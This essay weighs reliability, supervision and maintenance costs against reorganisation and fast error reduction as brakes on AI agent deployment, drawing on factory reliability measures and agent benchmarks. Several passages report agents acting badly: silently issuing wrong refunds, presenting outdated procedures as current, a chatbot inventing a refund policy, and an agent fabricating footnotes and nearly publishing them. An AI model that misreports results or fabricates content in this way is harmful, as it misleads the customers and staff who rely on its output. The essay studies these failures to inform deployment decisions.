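# Reliability and Maintenance Overhead as a Brake on AI Agent Deployment

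## What availability, failure rates and supervision mean for machines and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and web browsers, without a person directing each step. Agents can now finish long and difficult work, but they also fail, people have to check what they produce, and they need upkeep as the software around them changes. Factories have dealt with similar problems for decades, and their engineers have precise terms for them. Many of these terms also apply to agents, though some apply poorly.

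### A robot cell and a refund agent

A robot cell in a factory might spend all day lifting identical metal parts off a conveyor and loading them into a milling machine. An AI agent at an online shop might handle returns by reading the customer's message, looking up the order, checking the shop's rules and issuing a refund. Both do routine work that a person used to do.

One morning a sensor in the robot's gripper fails. The cell stops, a warning light comes on and the milling machine stands idle for two hours until a technician replaces the sensor. Everyone on the floor knows within a minute that something is wrong, and the loss is easy to count.

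An AI agent, by contrast, can make a mistake and keep working. Suppose a customer returns one of two items and the agent refunds both. It confirms the refund and moves on to the next customer, where it may make the same mistake. Someone in accounts notices three weeks later and corrects the payment in ten minutes.

Some agent failures do resemble the robot's. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The software enforces some of the rules. For example, an agent that tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error message. Other rules exist only in the written policy. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the agent enters the number of bags to charge for, and the software doesn't check that number.

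### Availability, and the two averages behind it

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from one failure to the next. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until normal work resumes. Availability is the share of required time in which the system works:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

If the robot cell runs 200 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair, its availability is 200 ÷ 202, or 99.0%. (A line of several machines that must all run at once does worse than any one of them.)

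The words "running time" matter in that definition. In Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, the entry *mean operating time between failures* (2015) covers only operating time, while the entry *time between failures* (2015) also includes the time a machine spends broken. The difference is trivial for the robot cell (200 hours versus 202), but not for a system that takes days to fix.

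Machines with the same availability can fail at very different rates, as a family of curves in the US Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007) shows. A cell that fails every 20 hours on average and takes 12 minutes to repair is also 99.0% available, but it needs a technician ten times as often as one with an MTBF of 200 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, which the manual treats as typical of complex systems, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−t/MTBF). A cell with an MTBF of 200 hours therefore has an 82% chance of running through a 40-hour week without a failure, but only a 37% chance of running the full 200 hours.

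Engineers also disagree about where a repair begins and ends. *Availability*, a short NASA note by Adams, separates "inherent" availability, which counts only unscheduled repair time, from "operational" availability, which also counts scheduled maintenance, waiting for parts and administrative delay. If the robot cell waits six hours for a sensor on top of the two hours of repair work, its availability drops from 99.0% to 96.2%. The buyer can't use the machine during any of that time, so operational availability is the better measure to apply to agents.

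### Stopping and getting it wrong

The availability formula doesn't account for a machine that keeps running but makes bad parts. If the gripper wears and starts setting each part down two millimetres off, the cell produces more scrap but its availability stays the same. Factories therefore measure defects separately, with gauges and inspectors. The right measure depends on the customer. The Army manual lists on-time departure as the airlines' measure for aircraft, but lists availability and accuracy together for hospital equipment.

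Like the worn gripper, agents mostly fail by delivering bad work rather than by stopping. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, and injected faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well with these faults, the sort that stop a machine, as without them. Yet on the customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model. These findings rest on only two benchmarks, and a language model judged the breaches.

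A silent error is a wrong result that gives no sign of being wrong. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe how one can arise without any single part visibly failing. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. They also cite a real case, a Deloitte Australia report for the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court.

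When errors are silent, most of the time to repair can be spent detecting them. A fault in the robot cell takes a minute to detect and two hours to repair. The refund agent's error took only ten minutes to repair, but three weeks to detect, and the availability formula counted the agent as up that whole time.

### Matching the measures

Pan and colleagues conclude that most established reliability engineering methods still work for AI systems, provided engineers rethink what counts as use, stress and repair. The nearest equivalents are roughly as follows.

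| In the factory | Nearest measure for an agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Running hours | Tasks attempted, task-hours or tool calls | An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person hours, so clock time is a poor guide to work done |
| MTBF | Average number of tasks from one failure to the next | Failures depend heavily on which task comes up; models don't wear out as grippers do |
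| MTTR | Time from an error until someone has found and corrected it | Correcting one result leaves the agent as it was; a lasting repair means changing the model, its instructions or its permissions |
| Availability | Share of required time in which the service responds | A service can respond all day with wrong answers |
| Defect rate | Share of finished tasks with a wrong result | The closest match, but office work seldom has a gauge to hold against the part |
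| Spare machine | A second agent, or a separate check | Copies of one model tend to fail on the same cases |

The spare machine is a form of redundancy, which means having extra machines, agents or checks so that work continues correctly when one fails. Even in a factory, redundancy adds repair work, since two machines break down about twice as often as one and somebody has to repair both. Its benefit also depends on the machines failing separately. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several units fail together, such as a power cut that takes out both robots. Electropedia's entry *common cause failures* (2015) notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Two agents built on the same model have a great deal in common, which is a problem for any scheme in which agents vote on an answer.

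Machines and agents also differ in the data available. A plant can calculate its MTBF from its own maintenance log, but Pan and colleagues could not point to an equivalent public record for agents, which would list each failure in real use alongside the amount of work done. Collections of incident reports exist, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks succeeded. Most public numbers about agents therefore come from tests.

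### Success rates, pass^k and time horizons

Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, and reliability is how dependably it does it. The usual test score is a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent gets the task right, which doesn't separate capability from reliability. An agent with a 95% success rate fails once in 20 tasks on average, and that figure is about as close as a test comes to a mean time between failures (MTBF).

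Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds on 80% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding four times out of four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for the same agent over four attempts is 99.8%. Which measure matters depends on the job. A programmer with a good automatic test can let the agent try four times and keep a version that works, but an agent that issues refunds moves a customer's money on the first attempt. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for the upkeep of industrial equipment, adopts pass^k because retries are impractical in such work, though by default it reports the measure for k = 1, which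 is the plain success rate.

The gap also appears in recent models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. In one group of 48 tasks, it got 54% right at least once and 31% right all three times. In another group of 18, it got no task right on any attempt.

Those two results give reason to question the assumption in the 41% example that attempts are independent. An agent may get some tasks right nearly every time and others never. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR reports on an agent built on GPT-5, an older model, attempting tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an average success rate of 80% is compatible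 with a pass^4 anywhere from 41%, if every attempt at every task has an independent 80% chance of success, to 80%, if the agent always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth. An employer would much prefer the upper end, both for the higher score and because a manager can learn which tasks the agent consistently fails and give them to a person.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the single-run success rate and reliability by success on every repeated run (pass^k). This convention is reasonable but doesn't account for the severity of failures, so an agent that misformats a date can have the same pass^k as one that deletes a file.

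The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the agent six times on each, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon isn't how long the agent works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, since METR's tasks are mostly software work, come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of the employer. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

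Horizons have risen fast enough to become hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and in November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. But a 50% success rate is far too low for a refund desk, which needs something like a 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which resemble each other, but this important assumption is an extrapolation.

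### Watching the agent and keeping it running

An agent's value to an employer depends on two kinds of human work as well as on its test scores. Supervision overhead is the time people spend instructing, checking and correcting agents. Maintenance overhead is the work needed to keep an automated system running as its parts and surroundings change. For the robot cell, supervision is the operator who watches it and inspects the parts, and maintenance is the technician with the new sensor. An agent has no sensors to wear out, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies migrate databases, change the format of their software interfaces and update the tools an agent relies on. Pan and colleagues add that such changes make earlier evidence of reliability out of date. A gripper's failure record from last year is still a fair guide to an identical gripper, but an agent's record may not hold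 after a new model or a rewritten returns policy, so someone has to test the affected parts again.

Supervision grows with the number of tasks, while maintenance grows with the number of changes, regardless of how many cases the agent handles. In an invented example, a clerk takes six minutes to process a refund and one minute to check a refund processed by the agent. One in 20 of the agent's refunds is wrong and takes ten minutes to fix, and upkeep takes ten hours a week. At 1,000 refunds a week, clerks would need 100 hours to do the work themselves, while the agent needs 35 hours of human time. At 100 refunds a week, a clerk would need 10 hours and the agent needs 12.5, so an equally accurate agent takes more human time than it saves. High-mix low-volume work, with many different products or cases and few repetitions of each, is closer to the second situation because every kind of case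 may need its own instructions and tests.

The shop could save the minute by not checking, but it would then find its errors the way the accounts department did. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same trade-off for AI agents. An unreliable agent can still be worth having if a person reviews its output before it takes effect, as programmers do with coding assistants. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review for the wide use of such assistants. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

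The adoption of agents in office and professional work may follow either what they can do or what they do dependably at an acceptable total cost. In the first case, longer time horizons should lead to wider use with little delay. In the second, time horizons could double and an office might change very little, because someone there would still have to read every result.

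## The case that reliability will set the pace

Some researchers, programmers and people in the AI industry expect offices to adopt agents only as fast as agents become dependable. Bryan Silverthorn, who directs work on autonomous AI at Amazon, argued in 2026 that unreliability is a bigger barrier to real use than limited intelligence, according to Tecla's *Why AI Agents Keep Getting Stuck in Pilot Mode*. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, goes further and argues that AI probably won't displace most white-collar workers in the foreseeable future.

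No single writer seems to make the whole argument, and even those who compare agents with factory robots don't apply factory figures to them. The version below combines several writers:

1. An agent's average score doesn't show whether an employer can depend on it.
2. Each failure costs somebody time, and so does looking for failures.
3. Those costs grow with the number of agents at work.
4. Automation therefore succeeds first in standardised, high-volume work.
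5. Much office work is varied.
6. So offices will adopt agents well after agents become capable of the work.

### Why a good average isn't enough

The Arachne Mag essay collects ten recent tests of realistic work and concludes that no model comes close to 90% on them. One model did score 96% on one test, but only when it had little material to read, and it scored under 15% with the longest material. Much of this evidence concerns capability rather than reliability. On a test of long professional projects, the best model completed 3% of them, which shows that it mostly couldn't do the work at all.

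Only three of the ten tests come with pass^k scores, and two of those show different patterns of failure. On TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro got 78% right on a single attempt and 29% right on all of five attempts. If every attempt had an independent 78% chance of success, the second figure would also be 29%, so the failures seem to be spread more or less randomly across tasks, unless the test's makers simply calculated the second figure from the first. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 got 37% right on a single attempt and 21% right on all of four, where independent attempts would give about 2%. The banking agent has the lower average, but it largely succeeds on the same tasks each time. A bank could in principle give it only those tasks, while a tax firm would have to check every return. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are already dated, but the contrast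 shows why an average can mislead a buyer.

One objection is that the problem disappears once agents are good enough, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but expect agents to stay well short of it, partly because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That reason is weak support for their case, because a harder benchmark doesn't make a fixed job, such as processing refunds, any harder. Agents could become nearly perfect at that job while still failing the newest benchmark.

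### Who pays for the failures

Stakenborg (2026), in *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, models the cost of failure. An agent attempts a task, a person checks the attempt, and the agent tries again until it succeeds. In one of her cases, the task would take a person eight hours at $150 an hour, or $1,200. The agent succeeds 38% of the time, so it needs 2.6 attempts on average. Each check takes a fifth as long as the task and so costs $240. Over all the attempts, checking costs $629 and computing $369, so the agent saves the employer about a sixth of the $1,200. Cheaper computing would help only modestly, because most of the remaining cost is the checker's time.

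Her model also implies that an agent saves time only if its chance of success is higher than the fraction of the job's time that a check takes. If a check takes a fifth of the time, a success rate just above 20% is enough to make up for the checking, which is a modest requirement. If a check takes nearly as long as the job, as it might for a legal opinion, the agent has to succeed nearly every time. The premise that failures are expensive is therefore much stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

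The model assumes that people catch every error they check for. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, gives reasons to doubt this, drawing on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An agent that rarely fails puts its supervisor in that situation. Supervisors also lose skills they no longer practise, and their successors may never have done the job. Friedrichsen warns that findings from industrial plants should be applied to AI with care. A reviewer who reads documents is more active than an operator watching a dial.

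More agents produce more work to check. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes a paper by researchers at MIT, WashU and UCLA in which machines take over most tasks and much of people's work becomes monitoring and verifying them. More checking isn't an obstacle in itself if output grows as fast, but the time each check takes limits how much one person can get done. In the invented refund shop, checking and correcting take a minute and a half per refund, against six minutes by hand. Leaving upkeep aside, each clerk can handle four times as many refunds as before, however many agents the shop runs. A perfect agent, which would need only the minute of checking, would raise that to six times. To go beyond that, the shop has to let some refunds through without checking them.

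### Assistance and automation

Rabanser and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean that a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, as with coding assistants. In automation, the agent's output is the final action, as with customer-service chatbots and unattended workflows.

In one case, a customer asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling to a family funeral, and it told him he could claim the discount after his trip. He bought a full-fare ticket. The airline then refused the refund because its policy excluded such claims, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had only drafted replies for an employee to check, the employee might have caught the mistake.

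Princeton's online dashboard for the study calls reliability a "hard prerequisite" for automation. The distinction between automation and assisted use explains how millions of people can use AI every day while few employers let it act alone. Forecasters therefore need to specify which kind of "adoption" they are predicting.

If an agent's stated confidence separates its good work from its bad, an employer can send out the most confident half unread and have people review the rest. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence was becoming more informative on customer-service tasks but not on more open-ended ones.

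### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, although the success rate rises by less each time. Availability is counted the same way.

| Rate | Nines | Wrong refunds in every 1,000 | Downtime in a year, if the rate is availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | One | 100 | 36.5 days |
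| 99% | Two | 10 | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | Three | 1 | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | Four | 0.1 | 53 minutes |

Intel (2023) set four nines of availability as a goal for the computer systems that run its factories.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that making self-driving cars reliable is a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of effort. He had taken a flawless Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. His team at Tesla then spent five years getting through two or three nines, with more still to go. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same claim about software, that going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, and going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again.

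The evidence for this is thin, though it's a plausible rule of thumb from people who know the work. Karpathy wasn't sure whether his team had reached two nines or three, and didn't say what he was counting. Gorman, who trains programmers, cites the experience of people who have built high-integrity software, and a graph by the software author Steve McConnell that relates engineering effort to the defects a team fixes before release. Neither Karpathy nor Gorman measured how much effort each successive nine takes.

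The lesson from self-driving cars may also apply poorly to office work. Karpathy applied it to jobs where failure has severe consequences, in which he included serious software engineering, and said that many jobs aren't like that. When Patel pointed out that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, Karpathy agreed that "bits" are vastly easier to work with than the physical world and that adoption should be much faster. He was less convinced by Patel's suggestion that language models already have the general understanding that self-driving teams spent years building.

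Within months, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* describes this as a dramatic reversal. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". This suggests that the first nines of reliability can come very quickly. But it's unclear from his remark how many nines the agents had reached, and reaching the first one suddenly is little evidence of how long the third will take.

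If the rule holds, a team working at a steady rate would cut failures tenfold at regular intervals, and sooner if its budget grew. But each nine is worth less than the one before. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and each correction takes ten minutes, going from 90% to 99% reliability saves 15 hours a week, while going from 99% to 99.9% saves only an hour and a half. For a similar reason, Gorman expects coding agents to settle at a "sweet spot" with a person still involved, because very effective checks would cost more than the extra autonomy is worth.

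An extra nine of reliability is worth much more if it lets the shop stop checking. Checking 1,000 refunds takes nearly 17 hours a week, so a third nine (99.9% reliability) that made the checks unnecessary would save more than 18 hours in all. Much of the value of reliability comes when an employer is willing to stop checking, which depends on how much an undetected mistake would cost. A developer can also spread the cost of adding a nine across all its customers, unless the remaining failures differ from customer to customer.

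### Which work goes first

Failures peculiar to one employer are more likely where work varies. Fuqua's *What a Radioactive Robot Arm Has Taught Me About Agentic AI* makes the fullest comparison with factory robots. Fuqua, who worked on a robot arm for nuclear emergencies at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1988, recalls that industrial robots existed for decades before they became common. In his account, they spread because manufacturers standardised their processes, which gave the robots consistent inputs, and because maintenance became predictable and prices fell until a robot paid for itself even on cautious assumptions about uptime and errors. The robots themselves didn't become dramatically smarter. This is one engineer's recollection, without figures, and it doesn't cover how robots fared where products varied.

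Fuqua suggests using an agent to sort a commercial bank's inbox, which receives hundreds of client requests a day. The agent would read each message, classify it, send it to the right team and flag anything unusual. The work is repetitive, success is easy to define and staff can catch errors before they spread. Even so, somebody has to be responsible when the agent treats an urgent wire transfer as routine, and the bank has to show regulators that the agent performs consistently even though its underlying model keeps changing.

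Programming is an exception to this pattern. It is varied work, yet coding agents were among the first to succeed commercially. Stakenborg attributes this to automatic tests, which make code easy to check. The premise is therefore more convincing if it covers work that is either standardised or easy to check.

A lot of office work is arguably neither. The Arachne Mag essay lists what standard benchmarks leave out, including ambiguous requests, unwritten knowledge and coordination with colleagues. It adds that businesses keep changing, so a model trained for a particular task may be out of date before the training pays off. Rabanser and colleagues note that a conventional failure rate assumes a known mix of demands, while agents can face almost anything. An employer with unusual work therefore can't simply take a failure rate from someone else's test.

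Still, none of these writers measures how much office work varies in ways agents can't handle. The premise that office work varies this way is probably the weakest, because language models deal with unfamiliar cases far better than 1980s robots did.

### What the view predicts

If reliability does set the pace, several things should follow:

- Assisted use should spread long before unattended use. It would count against the view if employers widely stopped reviewing consequential work while agents still got several per cent of it wrong.
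- Unattended agents should appear first in standardised work and in work that software can check. Rapid spread in varied work that only an expert can check would be strong evidence against.
- Human time per finished task should fall much more slowly than time horizons rise. That count has to include people out of sight. Karpathy suspected that driverless cars depend on more remote staff than passengers realise, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.
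- Success on repeated attempts should predict where employers use agents better than average scores do.

Stakenborg expects companies to find it worthwhile to give agents well-defined tasks of several weeks between late 2027 and mid-2028. She expects agents to carry out month-long plans without supervision at a 50% success rate in January 2029. She started from time horizons of no more than about five hours and assumed they would double every seven months. METR was already working with figures above 16 hours in May 2026, so her dates look too late.

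Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so slow adoption alone wouldn't confirm that reliability sets the pace. The Arachne Mag essay uses programmers as a better test, because they have already reorganised their work. It cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 developers, in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. The gap could come from people having to check and repair unreliable code, or from a shortage of products worth releasing.

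## The rival cases: errors fall too fast to matter, or reorganisation takes longer

Some forecasters and AI researchers accept that agents fail too often today but expect this to end soon, because errors are falling fast and software is easy to copy and correct. Research on earlier technologies suggests that adoption is slow because employers have to redesign work, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain people, which can take years even when the technology works well. If either account is right, failure rates are a poor guide to how fast offices will adopt agents.

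### Why errors may not matter for long

No single writer makes the whole case that errors will fall too fast to matter, either. The case starts from the differences between software and physical machines. A robot that welds car doors wears as it ages, and a factory benefits from a better one only after buying and installing it. An employer that rents an AI agent can switch to a better model without replacing any equipment. The similar trends in METR's 50% and 80% time horizons also suggest that reliability has so far risen along with capability.

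Small gains in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) begins with a simple case in which an agent has the same chance, p, of getting each step right. If one wrong step spoils the task, the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is

steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, makes the task ten times longer.

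The same formula gives a rough idea of how long unreliability might hold agents back. An employer that needs 99% success can give an agent tasks only about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. Closing that gap takes about six doublings. METR's horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so agents would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time in a little over three years, and sooner at the faster pace since. That estimate depends on accuracy staying the same from step to step, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that real models' accuracy changes over a long task, and that models may also correct their own mistakes.

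Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that AI progress outran her predictions within seven weeks. Reliability still lagged behind capability in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, but it solved only four of them reliably.

Work done in software is also cheap to redo. If the welding robot burns through a door, the factory has to scrap the door. An agent that writes a bad report can throw it away and write another, and an employer can restore yesterday's version of a file or a database. But a person or a program has to notice that the first attempt was bad. In Stakenborg's example, checking the repeated attempts cost more than the computing, so retries help most where software can do the checking.

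Some office work is hard to undo. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an employee of the research group asked agents to copy a finished article into the group's newsletter. One agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the "publish" button. A click would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Employers can make some of these actions reversible, for instance by holding outgoing emails for an hour, but the delay helps only if someone checks the emails in that time.

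Software repairs are also easier to spread than hardware repairs. A factory can copy a corrected program to all its identical robots, but it has to replace worn cables one robot at a time. Most of an agent's faults are in software. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy, a developer can correct its instructions and update every copy at once. A bad correction can spread just as quickly, so developers still have to test each change.

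Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, extends this idea to a whole company. Once an AI worker is as good as the best engineer, another copy "costs pennies", and the copies can pool what they learn. Copies of an AI chief executive could review every change to the company's code and answer every customer's message. Patel gave this only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and he was describing future AI able to do basically anything a person can.

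Agents may also take over much of the checking and upkeep. An agent can read another agent's work, test it and rewrite its instructions, whereas a welding robot can't find and replace a worn cable in the robot beside it. Cotra describes how manager agents might split a long project into pieces for worker agents, with all of them keeping detailed records. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more record-keeping than a human team would. She thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but that it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

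People already routinely copy, restore and correct software. But the case for a brief delay depends on claims that agents can check and maintain one another well enough to replace people, and those claims are mostly predictions.

### Why reorganisation may take longer

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a useful technology that spread slowly. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but electricity supplied only about 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and 11% in 1904 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). The share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

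Early electric motors worked, but factories gained little from them. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a Connecticut textile mill that in 1895 ran 1,200 looms from one electric motor, which took the place of an engine and turned the same kind of shafting. Changes like this could save energy, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost.

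The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and a few gave each machine its own motor. Managers no longer had to line machines up along a shaft, so they could place them in the order in which materials moved. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings, because the roof no longer had to hold up heavy shafting.

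David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked and weren't worth replacing. Electricity from central stations also stayed expensive until about 1914–17. When firms built new factories in the 1920s, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1%. Electricity contributed to this growth, but so did the end of mass immigration from Europe, a sharp rise in wages, and employers' reorganisation of jobs as well as machines.

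From this and similar cases, David concluded that a technology with very wide uses needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and regulations, and that these typically take "decades, rather than years". For the refund agent, the changes might include writing down unwritten rules, deciding how large a refund the agent may issue, agreeing with its supplier who pays for mistakes, and retraining clerks to handle the cases it passes on. A more accurate agent would make some of this easier, but people would still have to negotiate the contract and retrain the clerks.

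Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, tested the story on individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Over that period the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that didn't, so the late adopters were missing real gains. Damron points to three reasons for waiting:

- Factories that ran on water power switched less readily than those that ran on steam, which suggests that money already sunk in old equipment held them back.
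- Partnerships and individual owners switched less readily than corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise money.
- A nearby hydroelectric plant made electrification more likely, but only within 30 kilometres, because the grid was still limited.

Finance and distance are hardly obstacles to adopting agents, because an office can rent them by the month over the internet. Electrification may therefore overstate the likely delay, although the money sunk in old software and procedures is a closer parallel. Computers are perhaps a better precedent, since an office could buy them one desk at a time. Their benefits were also slow to appear. In 1987, about two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

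*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how reorganisation can distort measured productivity. Suppose ten people in a firm of 100 spend a year redesigning its procedures and training colleagues to work with agents. Output falls by about a tenth while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls. The new procedures and training are valuable, but they don't appear in the accounts. When they later raise output, the statistics overstate the improvement because no investment was recorded. The error in measured productivity first dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

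Counting this hidden investment in software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They found that AI's effect was still small but growing. The J-curve is weaker evidence for slow adoption than electrification is, because it concerns when gains show up in the statistics, and firms could adopt agents quickly and still produce one.

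Others think human-level AI would need no such wait. Steven Byrnes argues in *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai* that it could join the economy straight away, as skilled immigrants do. Patel (2025) quotes him in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and calls talk of slow diffusion "cope" for models that still lack the necessary abilities. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring one would also be less risky than hiring a person, because an employer that had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next.

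The comparison with immigrants leaves out that a skilled immigrant takes a job that employers, courts and insurers already understand, and can be held personally responsible for mistakes. Byrnes and Patel also have in mind AI that learns on the job as people do. In December 2025 Patel thought AI might take another five to ten years to do this as well as humans. Their argument is therefore about how quickly employers would adopt such AI once it exists, and applies less to today's agents.

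### How to tell the explanations apart

If errors fall too fast to matter, we would expect employers to stop reviewing agents' work within a few years of adopting them, even where mistakes are expensive. Human time per finished task should fall nearly as fast as time horizons rise. Use of agents should also jump in many kinds of work at once soon after a much better model comes out.

If reorganisation is the main constraint, adoption should stay slow even where agents seldom fail, and a more dependable model should have little effect in its first year or two. Spending on training and redesign should rise well before output does. New firms should also adopt agents much sooner than established firms doing the same work, just as new factories in the 1920s could start with a motor on each machine. Comparing the two may be the most useful test, because both can rent the same agents with the same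 failure rates. If reliability is the main constraint, the difference in when they adopt should be small.

A slow fall in the number of office jobs would be only weak evidence that unreliable agents are holding back deployment. Epoch AI expects people to move to other tasks as agents take over their current ones. For example, if an agent became better at preparing questions for a podcast, the staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Employment could therefore stay steady for years even in an office that had adopted agents quickly and trusted them completely.

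Reliability and reorganisation also overlap, because reorganising work can make it more reliable. When one shaft drove a whole factory, a breakdown could stop every machine. Once each group of machines had its own motor, Devine notes, a broken shaft stopped only that group. An office might hold refunds for a day before paying them, or let agents handle only small ones. Changes like these take time, so an outsider would see slow reorganisation, even though unreliable agents would be the reason for it.

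### Five points in dispute

The three explanations lead to different expectations about upkeep, long tasks, redundancy, variety and supervision.

| | If reliability sets the pace | If errors fall too fast to matter | If reorganisation sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | Each change to a model, a tool or a policy brings new tests, so the cost continues | One correction reaches every copy, and agents do most of the testing | Upkeep costs less than the initial redesign of the work |
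| Errors on long tasks | Small risks add up over many steps, so people have to check along the way | Small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible, and agents correct themselves | Long tasks cross departments, which have to agree new procedures first |
| Redundancy | Copies of a model share its mistakes, so a second agent catches too few | Extra attempts and checks are cheap enough to catch most mistakes | Extra agents don't settle who is liable for the mistakes that remain |
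| Variety | Each kind of case needs its own instructions and tests | General models cope with unfamiliar cases and share what they learn | Varied work takes longer to redesign, however dependable the agent |
| Supervision | Checking limits how much work one person can oversee | Agents do most of the checking, and people see only the doubtful cases | Staff need new skills and authority before they can supervise well |

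Few writers hold only one of these positions. Patel expects companies to adopt human-like AI very quickly, but on the variety of tasks he is closer to those who stress reliability. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this with training. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every such task would not be worthwhile.

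David stressed reorganisation, but he also gave upkeep a larger role than the last column shows. He argued that constant new software in the 1990s kept offices from settling into efficient routines, and he expected productivity gains from computers to remain limited by the time less skilled users spent learning and "futzing around" with new systems. Frequent new models could cause the same problems in an office that relies on agents, even if each model makes fewer mistakes than the last.

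## Downtime and maintenance in factories and in software agents

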